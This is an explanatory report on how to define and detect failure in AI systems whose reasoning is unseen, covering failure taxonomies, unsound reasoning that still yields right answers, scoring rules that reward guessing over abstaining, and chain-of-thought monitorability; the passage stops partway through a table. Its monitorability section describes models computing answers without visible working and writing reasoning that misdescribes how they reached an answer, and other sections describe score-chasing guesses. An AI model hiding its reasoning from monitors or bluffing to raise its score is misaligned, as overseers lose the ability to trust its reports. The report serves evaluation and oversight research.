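# Defining and Evaluating Failure in AI Systems When Their Reasoning Is Not Observed

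## What failure means and what an evaluator can see

Evaluating an AI system means deciding whether it did what its makers or users wanted. Most of the systems now being evaluated are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request, and agents, which use such models to run code or operate websites. The evaluator usually sets a task, collects the output, and compares it with a reference answer or a list of requirements. The evaluator mostly doesn't see how the system arrived at its answer, so this comparison can't distinguish a correct answer produced by a method that works in general from the same answer produced by a method that happened to work this time.

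A system's input, output, computation, stated reasoning and explanations are easy to confuse. Suppose someone asks a model to reduce the fraction 16/64. The input is the request and anything else the system receives with it. The output is what the system delivers to its user, which is an answer in this case but could be a file or an action in others. The computation is the internal process that produced the output. In a language model, this is a very long series of arithmetic operations on numbers set during training. Many models also write out steps towards their answer. That text is stated reasoning, or chain of thought when it comes before the answer. An explanation is any account of the output, whether the model wrote it beforehand, the model wrote it afterwards, or a separate program generated it. Stated reasoning can serve as an explanation, but it is not the computation, even though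 it looks like a transcript of it.

The evaluator also needs a specification of which outputs are acceptable for each input. For 16/64, the specification is simple because only 1/4 is acceptable.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build dependable computers defined terms for failure well before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides a system's state into an external part, which users can perceive, and an internal part, which they cannot. A failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong value in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

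Faults, errors and failures form a chain. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. The active fault produces an error, which may lead to further errors as the computation continues. If an error reaches the service users receive, the system fails. When one component serves another, a failure of the first acts as a fault in the second, and the chain starts over.

The chain can also stop before a failure occurs. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the external state. A backup, sometimes one that nobody designed as a backup, may mask the wrong value, or the system may overwrite the value or never need it. For example, a shop's program might miscalculate a discount for a customer who then abandons the order, so no one receives a wrong bill. An observer who sees only bills cannot count such cases.

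*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies these definitions to AI. It counts an unreachable service and text whose meaning is incorrect among the failures, and traces faults to algorithms, model design or data quality. It also notes that programmers write a conventional system's decision logic into its source code, whereas a neural network derives its logic from data. So when a language model fails, the fault may be a bad rule learned in training and spread across a great many parameters, and there may be no faulty line of code to find.

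Other fields order these terms differently. Khlaaf (2023) notes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that standards define the terms inconsistently, and follows the international vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. That vocabulary defines an error as either an erroneous state or a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. A programmer's slip is therefore an error, and the bad line of code that results is a fault. The 2004 usage also calls the bad line a fault, but uses "error" for the wrong state that arises when the line runs.

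From here on, this report uses the 2004 order of fault, error and failure, but defines failure more narrowly, as a delivered output that departs from what the specification requires. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, so an output can comply with the written specification and still be a failure, one that exposes a fault in the specification itself. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". The narrower definition lets an evaluator reach a verdict by comparing the output with the specification, both of which the evaluator can see. However, a careless specification will let careless outputs pass.

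### Right answers and sound reasoning

That definition does not include reasoning, so either a right or a wrong answer can come from sound or unsound reasoning.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Success on both counts | False positive, if the evaluator scores it as a success |
| Wrong answer by the specification | False negative, if the evaluator scores it as a failure | Failure on both counts |

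"Positive" here means a pass, whereas a positive result on a medical test is usually bad news. An evaluator who scores only the final output, a practice called outcome grading, can distinguish the rows of the table but not the columns.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three models write numbered solutions to hard physics questions, then labelled the final answer and the reasoning separately. They counted a solution as erroneous from the earliest step that makes a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. Under this rule, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, nor is leaving out a proof of something plausible. Of 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and clean reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

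Even when every step is visible, it is harder to judge whether the reasoning is sound (the column) than whether the answer is correct (the row). In a pilot for the study, six annotators scored the same 18 solutions. Their pairwise agreement was 0.93 on whether the answer was correct, 0.86 on whether the reasoning contained an error, and 0.43 on which step went wrong first. Judging reasoning "unsound" is therefore somewhat noisy, and the noise increases as evaluators try to locate the error more precisely.

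A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning if it memorised the item, guessed luckily, or made an error whose effect cancelled out. The opposite case, a wrong answer from good reasoning, tends to come from the specification, since in mathematics true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false conclusion. For example, Yeadon and colleagues discarded a question on metal fatigue that required a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that picked it would have lost the mark even if its reasoning was sound. After they removed ambiguous questions and corrected faulty reference answers, all 83 wrong answers came from solutions that contained an error. Wrong answers from good reasoning should reappear where the facts are uncertain, because a careful forecast of a 90% chance of rain is no worse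 if the day stays dry.

### A bad method that passes a test

Schoolchildren sometimes reduce fractions by striking out a digit that appears above and below the line. In 16/64 they cancel the 6s and get 1/4, which is correct. The method is nonsense, because the 6 in 16 stands for six units and the 6 in 64 for sixty, and cancelling is legitimate only for a factor that multiplies the whole of each number. Yet it also gives the right result for three other fractions:

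- 19/95 becomes 1/5
- 26/65 becomes 2/5
- 49/98 becomes 4/8, which is 1/2

On 12/24 it breaks. Striking out the 2s leaves 1/4, and the correct value is 1/2.

Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, study this family of accidents and tie it to the number of digits and the base in which one writes the fraction. The two-digit case needs only a little algebra. Write the numerator with digits *a* and *b* and the denominator with digits *b* and *c*, so that the fraction is (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*). Striking out *b* gives *a*/*c*. The two are equal exactly when

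*b*(10*a* − *c*) = 9*ac*.

For 16/64, both sides equal 36. For 12/24, the left side is 12 and the right side is 36. Of the 720 fractions of this shape with digits from 1 to 9, excluding those whose digits are all the same, only the four above satisfy the equation.

So digit-cancelling would get a perfect score on a test made up of 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, but it would fail 179 times out of 180 on a single fraction drawn at random from the 720. Only the choice of questions differs between the two tests. The perfect score on the four-question test is accurate for those four outputs, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of the method.

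Dependability engineers would call the digit rule a fault. The input 12/24 activates it, and the wrong fraction reaches the user. The input 16/64 is harder to classify because the rule ran but gave the correct value. One could say that the fault stayed dormant, or that the false step was an error that never reached the output. An evaluator who sees only "1/4" cannot tell which description is right. Under either description, the fault remains and could produce a wrong answer on another fraction.

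This can happen without anyone rigging the test. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) examined nearly 21,000 responses by real students on a mathematics platform, looking for correct answers with flawed explanations. In one example, a student works out (−8) − (−5) as "8 minus 5 is 3", then adds a minus sign because the question has negatives, and gets the right answer, −3. The same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Of the 343 flawed-but-correct responses, 71% came from two of the platform's 15 questions, both with numbers for which a common wrong method gives the right answer. An equation like 2*y* = 24 did not have this problem. The paper sensibly concludes that question writers can check known wrong methods against a question and change the numbers. That works for mistakes somebody has thought of, but a language model may have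 learned rules that no teacher has catalogued.

People also seem to scrutinize reasoning less when the answer is correct. Doron Zeilberger's foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017) retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once cancelled the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 in front of a class of engineering students. More than a minute and a half passed before anyone commented. This is only an anecdote, but the students could see all of the reasoning on the board.

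### The two jobs of an explanation

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 and adds, "Divide the numerator and the denominator by 16." This correctly justifies the answer, and anyone can check it without knowing anything about the model. But if the model's computation did something equivalent to striking out the 6s, the explanation is false as an account of what caused the answer. Had the model written "I cancelled the 6s", it would have described the cause accurately without giving a valid reason to accept the answer.

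A justification can support an answer without describing how the model produced it, and a causal account can describe how the model produced an answer without justifying it. Someone who wants to know whether 16/64 equals 1/4 needs a justification, whatever its origin. Someone who wants to know whether to trust the model with 12/24 needs the causal account, because the next output depends on the method the model actually uses. "Sound reasoning" can likewise describe either the text or the computation. Yeadon's team labeled texts, and a text without errors does not guarantee that the computation was sound.

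Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning is a true causal account of the computation. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) call an explanation misleading if the model's prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful to the model. They want developers to check an explanation's faithfulness before anything else about it, though they concede that faithfulness remains hard to define and measure. That order seems right for a reader who wants to understand the system, but it is too demanding for one who only wants to check an answer.

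People often guess from the text alone how a model reached its answer. The annotation scheme in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses the label "lucky guess" for a correct answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning, and "post-hoc rationalization" for a response that appears to give the answer first and make up the reasoning afterwards. An annotator can apply the first label by checking the argument, but the second is a claim about what happened inside the model. Reading can suggest that this happened, but firmer evidence requires experiments that alter the question or the text and record whether the answer changes.

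### Four ways reasoning goes unobserved

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Reasoning can be missing from that evidence for four reasons, and each leaves the evaluator in a different position.

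Sometimes a model computes its answer without writing out any steps, which leaves nothing to read unless the evaluator examines the network's internals. Models can now do a good deal this way. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra was tested by AISI and solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached about six. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. If so, the ability grows with general progress, even when no one is trying to produce it.

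In other cases the text exists, but the provider withholds it or shows the user only a summary. The provider's staff may be able to read text that outside evaluators cannot, so two evaluators of the same system may have different evidence. Yeadon and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the value of summaries and fuller traces for predicting correctness changed substantially with the strength of the reader and whether that reader could see the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes access to written reasoning as fragile in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and warns that technical and commercial pressures could end it.

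Written reasoning can be available to an evaluator but misdescribe the model's computation. This is harder to notice than missing reasoning because the text gives no obvious sign of a problem. For example, a model might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s but write that it divided the top and bottom by 16. A model that did divide by 16 would write the same explanation.

Finally, the reasoning may have been available once, but no record of it survives. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor can read the reasoning as the model produces it, but an investigator who arrives a month after the harm needs a saved copy. Running the model again on the same input may help, but a language model that samples its words at random can reach the same answer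 through different reasoning.

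## Defining failure from outputs alone

An evaluator who sees only outputs can define failure exactly if the task has a set of correct answers and a way to measure how far an output is from them. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico et al., 2024) constructs such a definition and uses it to prove theorems. Each part of the definition involves a choice that people also make when they design everyday grading schemes, usually without stating it.

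### Distance from the nearest correct answer

The definition starts from a set of possible inputs, each with one or more correct solutions, and a tolerance κ. A system fails on an input if its output is farther than κ from every correct solution, or if it never produces an output. It hallucinates if its output is wrong for the input it received but would be correct, within κ, for some other input in the set.

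Suppose the task is to give a number whose square is *a*, where *a* is a whole number from 1 to 100, and κ is 0.01. For *a* = 2, the correct solutions are 1.41421… and −1.41421….

| Output | Distance to the nearest correct solution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 0.004 | Correct |
| −1.41 | 0.004 | Correct |
| 1.4 | 0.014 | Failure |
| 3 | 1.586 | Failure and hallucination, because 3 is correct for *a* = 9 |
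| 40 | 38.586 | Failure |
| Nothing, ever | Infinite | Failure |
| "I don't know" | 0, by convention | No failure |

The task needs a tolerance because the square root of 2 has no finite decimal expansion, so no printed output could match it exactly. The verdict also depends on the size of the tolerance. For example, the output 1.4 would pass with κ = 0.02. Measuring the distance to the nearest correct solution lets −1.41 pass, though a marker whose answer key listed only the positive root would reject it.

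Counting silence as failure extends the term beyond wrong outputs. It also creates a practical problem, because someone who has waited an hour for a program can't tell whether it will finish in the next minute. Real tests use a time limit instead, so a slow system can fail a question it would have answered correctly.

The definition of hallucination counts a wrong answer as plausible only if it is correct for a different question, so, oddly, 3 is a hallucination but the near miss 1.4 is not. The schoolchild's digit-cancelling rule also produces a hallucination in this sense when it turns 12/24 into 1/4, the right answer for 16/64. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word more loosely, for any plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.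 Every date is somebody's birthday, so these answers are hallucinations under both definitions.

### Abstention and usefulness

By convention, "I don't know" has zero error, so a program that always prints it never fails. Bastounis and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it always either answers correctly or abstains, and they concede that a system that always abstains is reliable but not particularly useful. Kalai and colleagues describe a less extreme system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate.

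Usefulness therefore needs its own measure. The simplest is coverage, the share of inputs the system answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses the theory of computation to study the conflict between abstaining to avoid hallucination and guaranteeing an answer on a large set of inputs.

The conflict also shows up in ordinary test results. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini gave more correct answers, but almost four times as many wrong ones. Of the questions each model answered, GPT-5-mini got about 43% right and o4-mini about 21%. Someone who can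 easily check every answer might still prefer o4-mini.

### When a system that always answers must fail

On some problems, abstention is the only way to avoid failure. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that looks too easy to require abstention. A patient receives a drug at two rates, *a*₁ and *a*₂ units per second, for *x*₁ and *x*₂ seconds. The total dose must be 1 unit, and the total time should be as short as possible. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, the answer is to use only the faster rate, for 2 seconds.

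The difficulty starts when the question gives each rate as a computer program instead of a fraction. Given a precision *n*, the program returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the true rate. Many programs can describe the same number. For one half, one program might return 0.5 every time, while another returns 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on. In the paper's terms, a consistent reasoner always gives an answer, and if it is right on one description of a problem, it is right on every equivalent one.

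The theorem covers specially built collections of such problems, with κ set to 0.1. Some algorithm solves them all if each problem comes with a single fixed description, but any algorithm that has to accept every description and always answer fails on infinitely many of them, however much time and memory it has.

Ties roughly explain why. When both rates are 1/2, any way of splitting the 2 seconds between them is optimal. If the second rate is even slightly larger, the only optimal plan is to use it alone. An algorithm that reads increasingly accurate approximations of the rates will eventually detect any difference, but if the rates are equal it will keep reading forever. Each collection has only one tied problem, so when every problem has one fixed description, the algorithm can store the description of the tie and recognise it. When it must accept all descriptions, it has to stop reading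 at some point and commit to a plan. An adversary can then write rate programs that simulate the algorithm until it commits, and then introduce a tiny difference that makes the plan wrong.

Ties also make checking harder than solving. Suppose the algorithm proposes 2 seconds at the first rate, and a checker is given a correct plan, 2 seconds at the second rate. If the rates are equal, both plans are right, but if the second rate is slightly faster, the algorithm's plan is wrong. The checker can't determine from its correct plan which case applies. Bastounis and colleagues prove that any checker that always gives a verdict will misjudge infinitely many cases, even when it is given a true solution. A randomised checker can't be right with probability above one half on every input either.

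For one description of the tied problem, an algorithm can also output a correct plan that nobody can prove correct from the standard axioms of mathematics. A grader who required a proof with every answer would reject this plan. Bastounis and colleagues define a "logically correct explanation" as such a proof, so this result limits explanation in the sense of justification. A causal explanation could still be given, for instance that the algorithm looked the answer up.

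A system that is allowed to give up avoids all of this. It takes a time limit along with the question, and either returns a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know". It answers any problem without a tie if the limit is long enough, and always abstains on the tied problem. It needs the limit because no system can tell the tied descriptions from the others without one.

### How far the theorem reaches

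Bastounis and colleagues model an AI as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. This assumption strengthens the negative result, because it means better hardware can't remove the failures. Their other assumptions make the theorem less relevant to systems in use.

The theorem requires inputs of unlimited length. Bastounis and colleagues defend this by arguing that a person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of an arbitrarily long string like 00…01, so a machine that matches people should be able to as well. But the failing question they know how to construct is about as long as the system's own program. In MATLAB, it is at most 3,300 characters longer. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, so a question built this way from the whole model would be hundreds of billions of characters long. They reply that shorter failing questions will usually exist, and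 that only the code for basic arithmetic counts toward the length. That is plausible for conventional software, but a neural network need not have a separate part for arithmetic.

The problems are also unusual. A nurse who types in rates of 1/10 and 1/2 has given the system fractions that it can compare directly, so the theorem doesn't prevent a correct answer. Bastounis and colleagues show ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced solving one problem of this family and getting another wrong, but chatbots in 2024 made many arithmetic mistakes that can be explained without a theorem.

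A system can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely. A calculator that went wrong only on whole numbers ending in twelve zeros would fail on infinitely many inputs, but a number with random digits would trigger the fault about once in a trillion tries. In response to earlier impossibility results about language models, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that the probability of hallucinating can become negligible with enough good training data, even though the set of bad inputs stays infinite. Those earlier results rest on problems that no algorithm can solve, and Bastounis and colleagues stress that theirs does not. But their theorem also concerns the number of failing inputs and doesn't establish how often users would encounter them.

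Many answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, finding the prime factors of 8051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the result. An evaluator can rely on checking for tasks like this one, but should not assume that every task allows it.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A definition of failure is used to judge individual outputs, and a test combines those judgements into a score. Most tests report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining never maximises the expected score under right-or-wrong grading,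 whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

They also looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model mark responses out of ten. Its instructions might still favour a bluff, because a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" response with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scoring rule can affect how later models behave.

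Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold *t* into the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A guess with a 60% chance of being right fares as follows.

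| Threshold *t* | Cost of a mistake | Expected score of the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and so does the 2026 paper.)

Penalizing mistakes is an old idea that the American SAT once used. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty. When the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends on a number that the models could not take into account, with harsher penalties favoring more cautious models. Once the question states the penalty, the best policy at every threshold *t* is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. An evaluator can test for this policy from outputs alone by asking the same questions at several thresholds and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions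 at each.

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on SimpleQA with and without a scoring rule stated in the question. They also tested a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. With no stated scoring rule, the safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would have dropped it. With a stated penalty of one point per mistake, it raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that always abstains.

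GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini when the question asked for a best guess and put no penalty on mistakes. It abstained on only 1.5% of questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test had therefore come from abstaining rather than from weaker knowledge.

Stated thresholds don't define how a model should behave when users give none, which is usually the case. The right threshold also depends on the stakes, because a made-up expansion of an acronym matters less than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A single penalty for all mistakes also treats a date that is wrong by one day the same as one that is wrong by a century. The distance in the definition by Bastounis and colleagues distinguishes such errors for numbers, but there is no obvious distance between a true biography and one with two false sentences.

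### Forecasts and decisions

A forecast is harder to grade because a single result, like the dry day after a 90% chance of rain, doesn't show whether the forecast was good. So the evaluator has to judge many forecasts together. One requirement is calibration, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 90% of the days given a 90% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

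Calibration alone is too weak a standard, just as never failing was too weak a standard for answers. Suppose it rains on 12 days out of 40. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster gives 90% on 10 days, 9 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 30 days, 3 of which are wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated and much more useful.

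A proper scoring rule can separate the two forecasters. It is a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. One example is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where rain counts as 1, no rain as 0, and lower scores are better. If the true chance of rain is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is

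*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. If the true chance is 0.9, an honest report has an expected score of 0.09, and a claim of certainty has 0.10. Without the squares, the expected gap would be 0.18 for the honest report and 0.10 for the claim of certainty, so exaggerating would give a better score. Over the 40 days, the forecaster who always announces 30% averages 0.21, and the more informative colleague averages 0.09.

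Even a proper scoring rule can give the worse forecast a better score on a single day. If the day stays dry, a 90% forecast of rain scores 0.81 and a 10% forecast scores 0.01, where lower is better. Over 100 such days, if 90 are wet, the 90% forecasts total 9 and the 10% forecasts total 73.

Some benchmarks grade how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, includes a measure of calibration error. Kalai and colleagues object to treating this as a measure of hallucination. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the maximum error if they are all right. Calibration error is useful for judging whether users can rely on the stated confidence, but it doesn't measure how many answers are false.

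Decisions raise the same difficulty as forecasts. Suppose a system recommends a treatment that cures 90% of patients over an equally safe one that cures 60%, and the patient isn't cured. The recommendation is a success if the specification requires the treatment with the best odds, but a failure if it requires a recovery. Under the second specification, every sound decision that turns out badly through bad luck is also a failure.

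People tend to slip from the first specification to the second. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the result added no evidence about the quality of the choice. Across five studies, they still rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. The first study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same bias in a preregistered replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

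An evaluator of an AI system may not have the information behind a decision, and in that case the result is legitimate evidence about the decision. Suppose one treatment cures 90% of patients and another cures 60%. A patient is four times as likely to remain uncured under the second treatment, so a bad result should raise some suspicion about the choice. Confirming that suspicion requires a series of cases. Over 20 patients, the better treatment should fail about twice and the worse one about eight times.

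### Tasks with no valid specification

All these methods need a correct answer, or at least a true frequency, to compare the output with. Sometimes one exists but the evaluator doesn't have it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. An evaluator who sees only the question and the response can't tell that the answer is about the wrong kind of phone.

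In other cases, there is no plausible connection between the data and what the system is supposed to predict. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 reported cases of harm from AI and other data-driven systems that didn't work, and puts these "conceptually impossible" tasks in a separate category. Its main example is inferring criminality from a person's appearance, which researchers at Harrisburg University claimed in 2020 to do "with no racial bias". Many of the other cases involved questions with a correct answer, such as whether someone had committed fraud. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state cleared him two years later.

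A developer could easily test such a system by collecting photographs, labelling each with the person's criminal record, and marking each output right or wrong against the label. Because a criminal record depends on what the law forbids, whom the police stop and what a court decides, even a high score would only measure how well the system predicts records in that collection. Identical twins can have nearly the same photograph and different records. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't help, since even a perfectly calibrated probability would still be a prediction of the records.

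The evaluator therefore has to judge the specification before using it, and Raji and colleagues find no general formula for doing so. "Fitness for intended use" is not a usable standard when the intended use is impossible. The vendor's claims are inadequate if meeting the vendor's specification wouldn't solve the problem, and the expectations of everyone affected cover much more than whether the product works. Raji and colleagues also admit that the case against a whole task can rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, so a critic who wants to have a product for that task withdrawn may also need evidence of more ordinary failures.

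## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

An evaluator can correctly check every output against a valid specification and still pass unsound work, because some errors inside a system never reach its output. Software testers studied this problem long before language models existed, and their account of when an error stays hidden also applies to written reasoning, with one important qualification.

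### How an error stays hidden

In the early 1990s, Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, divided the chain from fault to failure into three steps:

1. Execution: the input makes the program run the faulty code.
2. Infection: the faulty code puts a wrong value into the program's internal state.
3. Propagation: the wrong value changes the output.

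If the sequence stops at any point, the output is correct. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) describes a program meant to return the middle of three numbers. One of its lines picks the second number where it should pick the first. Given 5, 3, 4, the program never runs that line. Given 3, 3, 5, it runs the line but still stores the right value, because the first two numbers are equal. Given 2, 1, 3, it returns 1 instead of 2. The digit-cancelling rule similarly applies a faulty step to 16/64 and gets the right answer.

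Rounding in a later step can also hide a wrong intermediate value. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a model's solution to a question about the second term of a continued fraction. That term was the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but both round down to 3, so its answer was correct. If the question had asked for the third term, which is the whole-number part of 1 divided by the sum's fractional part, the model's sum would have given 3 instead of 1.

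Rounding down hides errors because many inputs lead to the same result. Voas and Miller compare the number of possible inputs to a step with the number of possible outputs, and expect faults to go undetected where inputs far outnumber outputs. Questions that a computer can grade often end in such a step. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that many AI benchmarks use, requires each answer to be a whole number from 0 to 999, so its questions often ask for a remainder or for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

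Suppose a system has a flawed step that runs on 20% of inputs, corrupts an intermediate result in half of those cases, and changes the answer in a tenth of the corrupted ones.

| Stage | Inputs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The flawed step runs | 200 |
| It corrupts an intermediate result | 100 |
| The answer is wrong | 10 |

The reasoning is unsound in 10% of runs, but only 1% of all runs give a wrong answer. A test of 50 random questions therefore has about a 60% chance of showing no wrong answers. If the evaluator could recognise a corrupted intermediate result, the chance of missing the problem would drop to about 0.5%. The count of unsound runs depends on the definition, and would double if it included the 100 runs in which the flawed step produced a correct value.

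Hidden errors are common in real software. Abou Assi and colleagues wrote a check for each of 395 real bugs to detect when the program's state goes wrong. For every failing test, they found about 38 tests in which the state was wrong but the output was right. These cases were more common in tests of large parts of a program than of small ones. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) also found many more hidden errors when the inputs went to the whole system, and recommends checking intermediate steps in that situation.

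A tester can inspect a program's actual state, but a reader of a model's solution sees only text. When a false step is followed by a right answer, the error may have cancelled out, or the answer may never have depended on that step.

### Human checks of mathematical solutions

Wang, Yang and colleagues had people read solutions by general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics. The annotators looked for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They ignored minor slips that didn't affect the answer and mistakes that the model corrected. They rejected one solution by Llama-3.1-70B that describes what to calculate in seven steps with headings, but states the correct answer, 245, without doing any of the calculations.

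Wang, Yang and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of automatically accepted answers whose reasoning is flawed. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the grader accepts 990 answers, of which 90 are unsound, so the rate is about 9%. Medical statisticians instead use the term for the share of bad cases that pass, which in this example is 90 out of 100, or 90%.

On AIME questions, the general-purpose models had higher rates than the mathematical models. Even a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 40 times its size. For the largest Qwen model, the rate rose with difficulty, from school competition problems to AIME to olympiad problems.

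The study also compared two small Qwen models on 90 AIME questions. The one trained with rewards for correct final answers had a false positive rate of 25.9% (7 flawed solutions out of 27), against 16.0% (4 out of 25) for its standard counterpart. This fits the worry that rewarding only answers encourages bad reasoning, but the evidence is weak because the counts are so small.

A presented solution can also contain errors that the reasoning before it did not. A newer model, which reasons at length before presenting a solution, got 69 AIME answers right. In two of these, the presented solution contained an error that was absent from the reasoning.

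### Counting any success among many attempts

Researchers often let a model attempt each question *N* times and count the question as solved if any attempt is right. This score is called pass@*N*. Suppose each attempt has probability *s* of reaching the right answer soundly and *u* of reaching it unsoundly. The chance of a pass is then

1 − (1 − *s* − *u*)^*N*,

whereas the chance of at least one sound solution is

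1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*.

If a model cannot solve a question soundly (*s* = 0) but gets it right by accident 1% of the time, it has a 1% chance of passing with one attempt and a 92% chance with 256. The extra attempts only add chances for an accident. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would get 64% of AIME questions right at least once if it had 1,024 attempts at each.

Wang, Yang and colleagues compared pass@*N* with having a separate model pick one of the *N* solutions. Pass@*N* was much higher under automatic grading, but the difference was smaller after people removed the false positives. Pass@*N* is a poor measure of how well a model reasons, though it may still be a fair measure if a later step can recognise a correct answer, as with the factors of a large number.

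### Six kinds of false positive

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for final answers. They collected 680 solutions to 170 competition questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types, which four human annotators revised and used to classify the solutions.

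| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't 0 | 34 |
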